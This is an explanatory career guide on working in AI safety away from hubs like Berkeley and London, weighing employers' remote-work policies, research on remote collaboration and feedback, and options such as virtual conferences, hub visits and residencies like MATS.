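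Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a database that would let organisations share information about applicants and programme participants who consent. It may soon help employers find people who did well in a programme but have few contacts. The pilot involves organisations in the United States, so it may not help people elsewhere yet.

Someone who applies for 20 suitable jobs and gets no interviews probably needs a stronger piece of work to show, and joining more job channels won't help. Someone who gets interviews but only hears about advertised posts probably needs more people in the field to know their work, so a joint project would be a better use of their evenings than another course. If savings are running low, it is usually wiser to go back to paid work and keep one small project going than to spend another six months searching full-time.

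## What is harder without a hub, and what helps

In a comment on *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, a member of LessWrong's three-person team gave a practical reason why employers want people to move. The commenter had liked working remotely for a technology company, where managers planned each quarter in advance and distance rarely slowed a project down. Alignment work seemed different because people often have to figure out what to do before they can start, and that takes constant conversation.

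The commenter guessed that LessWrong could go remote "with maybe only a 30-40% performance penalty" if the team did almost nothing but build website features. At that rate, three people working apart would get about as much done as two in the same room. But the team also spent a lot of time deciding how to help with alignment at all, and the commenter thought working remotely would hurt that work more. The commenter expected most alignment organisations to have similar trouble because they are small and have few people to coordinate the work.

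The commenter appears to be Robert, a software engineer whose post *My thoughts on direct work and joining LessWrong* describes looking for a remote job in 2022. In February, Robert asked which alignment organisations hired remotely and got a few suggestions, but applied to none of them. By April, Robert was more worried about how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and talked to family about leaving Los Angeles. Robert joined LessWrong's team on 5 July, after a work trial in Berkeley. Robert had worked remotely in an ordinary software job but never in alignment, so the 30–40% figure is a guess.

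Other people in the thread thought employers were turning away good candidates. One argued that willingness to move is a poor sign of ability at alignment research. *Remote AI Alignment Overhang?*, a LessWrong post from March 2023 or earlier, makes the fullest case for this view. It argues that people with little money, elderly parents or no family safety net risk far more by moving to the Bay Area than people from wealthy families do. They are also less likely to have a famous university or employer on their CV to get them noticed, so employers may underestimate how many of them there are. Some might move later for a secure senior job but can't risk moving for a junior one. The writer wanted a remote job, and admitted to being an outsider who didn't know how large or talented this group was.

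An employer could lose excellent candidates by insisting on an office and still be right that its team works better in one. Employers have settled on quite different rules:

| Organisation | Arrangement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Preferred summer fellows in London but considered people who couldn't move; had one fully remote fellow the year before | 2023 |
| FAR.AI | In the Bay Area, but friendly to remote work | 2023 |
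| Anthropic | Expected staff in its California office about a quarter of the time | 2022 |
| Centre for Effective Altruism | Remote-first | 2022 |
| AE Studio | Programme manager for alignment research, remote within the US | 2026 |
| 10a Labs | Tester of AI systems' security, remote within the US | 2026 |
| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer in San Francisco | 2026 |

(The entries for the Center on Long-Term Risk and FAR.AI come from replies in *Alignment-related jobs outside of London/SF*, and the one for Anthropic from someone who had spoken to the company. The 2026 entries are adverts on the Effective Altruism *Opportunities Board*. The older arrangements may have changed.)

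"Remote" in an advert may only mean remote within one country, and the employer may also expect some shared working hours. In an older forum comment, Andy Jones, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote that the company thought working on site was worth it for the culture, but that most of the difficulty with remote staff came from time zones. It helps to ask employers which countries they can hire in, which hours applicants would have to share with the team, and how often they would need to visit.

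### What studies of remote teams found

Melanie Brucks and Jonathan Levav tested whether people come up with fewer ideas when they meet by video. They randomly paired 1,490 staff at a telecommunications company's sites in five countries and had each pair meet in person or by video to invent product ideas and choose one to submit. Nature Asia reports that pairs who met in person had more ideas, and more creative ones, but pairs on video were just as good at choosing between them. Scientific American reports that the submitted ideas didn't differ in quality. In their laboratory experiment, pairs averaged about 17 ideas in person and about 15 by video.

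Because the pairs were random, this is good evidence that video itself made the difference. CORDIS's *Do virtual meetings kill creativity?* reports that Brucks doubts more practice with video calls would remove the difference. But two people inventing a product is very different from a research team working together for a year. Horvát and Uzzi (2022), in *Virtual collaboration hinders idea generation*, call the study a first step. The researchers also had to exclude a group of engineers in Poland who met in a hotel and, according to Medical Xpress' *Videoconferencing hinders creativity* (2022), were too distracted by the coffee and cookies.

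*Remote collaboration fuses fewer breakthrough ideas* (Lin, Frey and Wu, 2023) compared teams in one city with teams spread over several, using 20 million papers and 4 million patent applications. It counted a paper as disruptive if later work tended to cite it without also citing the papers it built on. About 28% of papers by teams in one city were disruptive, compared with 22% when team members were more than 600 km apart.

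Much of that gap came from other differences between the teams. When Lin and colleagues controlled for field, period, team size and individual authors, among other things, the gap shrank to about one paper in a hundred (20.4% against 19.5%). Distant teams' papers also got more citations in their first five years. These results are weak evidence that working remotely does much harm, though the data don't cover projects that failed before anyone wrote a paper.

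The findings about who does what should worry newcomers more. In 89,575 papers whose authors had stated their contributions, Lin and colleagues found that the same scientists helped to conceive the research 63% of the time when their team was in one city, but only 51% of the time when it was spread out. Seniority made little difference in one-city teams. In remote teams, two authors with similar citation counts had a 33% chance of conceiving the research together, compared with 23% if one had 10,000 times as many citations as the other. Part of this contrast may arise because authors in the same city are often students and their supervisors. Even so, a junior member of a remote team may well run experiments for a question that other people chose.

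Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2023), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, measured feedback similar to what people miss without a hub. They studied 1,055 software engineers at a large online retailer, where colleagues review code before it goes live. Before the pandemic, engineers whose whole team sat in one building got 23.9% more comments on each program than engineers whose team was split between two buildings. Most of this advantage disappeared when the offices closed and everyone worked from home. From this change, the researchers estimated that sitting near teammates increased feedback by 18.3%, or about one and a half comments per program.

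Splitting a team between the retailer's two buildings, a ten-minute walk apart, reduced feedback as much as putting teammates several states apart. When a single distant colleague joined a team, feedback dropped sharply even among those who still sat together, probably because the whole team's meetings moved online. An employer who won't make an exception for one excellent remote candidate may be worried about the effect on the rest of the team.

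New and young engineers gained the most from sitting together, while experienced engineers wrote less code when they sat near their teammates. Emanuel and colleagues think this helps explain why studies of remote work disagree. Studies of experienced staff tend to find that they get more done remotely, while studies of work quality, especially among beginners, are less favourable to remote work. *The impact of teleworking on employee idea generation* argues that distance can also help people think, because those who control their own hours and interruptions can give hard problems longer stretches of attention.

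This affects who gets remote jobs. The retailer hired older engineers while its offices were closed and went back to hiring younger ones when the offices reopened. If AI safety employers behave the same way, a remote role will be easier to get as a second job in the field than as a first.

### Volunteers with no office to lose

These studies compare remote work with working in the same room or city, but someone in Lima who joins a Discord server would usually otherwise be working alone, so even a few comments are a gain. The 18% loss of feedback at a retailer can't be used to predict how much feedback they will get from strangers. The loss could be far larger, because the retailer's managers expected engineers to review each other's code when asked, while nobody on a public server has to reply.

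Remote volunteers can usually find tasks, but they may have to ask for a say in what the project studies. They can join before the team settles on a question, or ask to attend the planning call. It also helps to agree on who will review their work, because colleagues may not notice when they are stuck. Emanuel and colleagues found that women asked fewer coworkers for feedback when they couldn't do so in person, so naming a reviewer for everyone may help the people least likely to ask.

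It may also be better to join a fully remote team than to be the only remote member of a team that shares an office, where the others can make decisions over lunch without you.

### Independence from a close-knit scene

Living far from the hubs could make it easier to avoid groupthink. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes a field in which researchers and funders live and work in a few buildings in a few cities, and often share friends, houses and partners. It argues that this makes groupthink more likely and lets a few ideas dominate the field's priorities. One example is mechanistic interpretability. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called it "misguided" and blamed its prominence partly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Researchers who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing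 methods.

A person in Manila who reads LessWrong every evening and asks for feedback in the AI Alignment Slack gets much the same opinions as a person in Berkeley, a little later, so distance alone won't make them think independently. They are more likely to do so if they also talk to people outside the field, such as a statistician or a language researcher at the nearest university. Those conversations could save them from reinventing a method, and might give them something to contribute that people in Berkeley lack.

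Outsiders can also find it harder to join research teams. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for a new research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone already known than to vet "a random person from the internet". For most beginners, being known probably matters more than being independent, and they can keep their own opinions after they get to know people in the field.

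### What helps, starting with the cheapest

**Regular video calls** take time but no money. A fixed weekly call with one or two collaborators is easier to keep up than calls arranged whenever someone gets stuck. It makes sense to collect ideas in writing beforehand. *Getting with the times*, a 2018 review of research on group decisions, cites evidence that groups produce more ideas by chat and email because nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. But it reports that virtual teams tend to make worse decisions than teams that meet in person. The pairs in Brucks and Levav's experiment chose ideas just as well on video as in person, so the call is probably best kept for comparing ideas and picking one. If people need to think of ideas during a call, Brucks suggests turning the cameras off so they can walk and look around.

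**A local group** takes an evening and perhaps a bus fare to attend. Its members may know less about AI safety than people online, but they can work at the same table and notice when someone stops coming. It can also lead to a job. BlueDot Impact initially rejected one person who works in AI safety from Christchurch, New Zealand. They taught BlueDot's material at their university anyway, and BlueDot later hired them, partly because the teaching showed that they cared about its mission.

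EA Connect is a **virtual conference** that runs for three days over a weekend, with talks, a career fair and one-to-one meetings. *Save the date* (2025) describes it as a way for people outside the main hubs to get involved, and reports that the 2024 edition, then called EAGxVirtual, had more than 1,000 participants from over 75 countries.

In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?*, Ollie, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism's community events programme, compared an earlier virtual edition with in-person EAGx conferences. The comparison used a survey from early 2023, three to eight months after the events. It counted someone as a new connection if the attendee now felt comfortable asking them for a favour.

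| Average per attendee, late 2022 | Virtual | In person |
|---|---|---|
| New connections | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Connections that might help their career or work | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Cost to the organisers | $50–80 | about $880 |

The people who answered may have enjoyed the events more than those who didn't, and only some of the new contacts will have lasted. Still, three or four people to ask for a favour is a very good result for a weekend at home. Watching an in-person conference from home seems to work much less well. At EA Global London in 2021, online participants made 2.4 connections on average, compared with 10.2 for in-person attendees, who were probably too busy talking to each other to meet people online.

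At a virtual conference, it helps to book meetings and join small discussion groups, because virtual conferences are worst at creating chance encounters. After a computing conference moved online in 2020, most survey respondents thought its Gather rooms and Slack channels were worse for socialising than a physical conference, according to *A report on the first virtual PLDI conference* (2020). In *Face-to-face or face-to-screen*, Emma Zajdela, Daniel Abrams and colleagues compared five virtual and four in-person meetings meant to start new scientific collaborations. Northwestern University's *Study reveals why in-person conferences still matter in a virtual world* (2025) reports that assigned discussion groups strongly affected who later teamed up in both formats, although people who met in person got to know more of the other attendees. Meeting in a session predicted a later collaboration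 even more strongly online than in person. This may be because people online met only in the formal sessions and were more focused there, according to Advanced Science News' *Computer model determines how conferences can be primed for collaboration*.

**A short visit to a hub** is the first option that is expensive. 80,000 Hours suggests planning one around a conference or local meetup. EA Global's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* lists conferences in San Francisco on 19–21 March 2027 and in London on 28–30 May 2027. Travel grants can cover some of the cost, but applying early is safer. *A reflection on EA Global London* reports that recipients at the 2025 conference used about 98% of the travel money the organisers had approved, up from 70–75% in the past, so there is probably less left for late applicants.

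The BlueDot employee in Christchurch travels regularly to meet people and thinks they learn a lot more in a hub. They recommend staying on after a conference to visit the shared offices nearby. Visitors can email the person who runs an office, explain why they care about AI safety and ask to meet some researchers. In the employee's experience, most of these requests succeed. It helps to bring a project, even a half-finished attempt to reproduce a paper, so that visitors have specific questions to ask over lunch. It also helps to arrange a few meetings by message before flying, because visitors who have already talked with a researcher online can spend lunch on the problem they are stuck on instead of introducing themselves.

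**A temporary residency** comes closest to working in a hub. MATS has offices in Berkeley and London, and its fellowships have supported 446 researchers, according to Ryan Kidd, who co-leads it. On the AISafety.com *Jobs* page, London AI Safety Research Labs advertised a summer 2026 programme in London for entry-level applicants. There is some evidence that the benefits of a stay can last. At the retailer that Emanuel and colleagues studied, engineers who had spent more time on teams that sat together kept writing better code after everyone began working from home.

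Residencies are hard to get into. Applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years, and Transformer describes it as nearly as competitive as Harvard. A residency also means leaving home for a while. People who can't leave may get more from saving for one well-planned visit a year and keeping up weekly calls with the people they meet.
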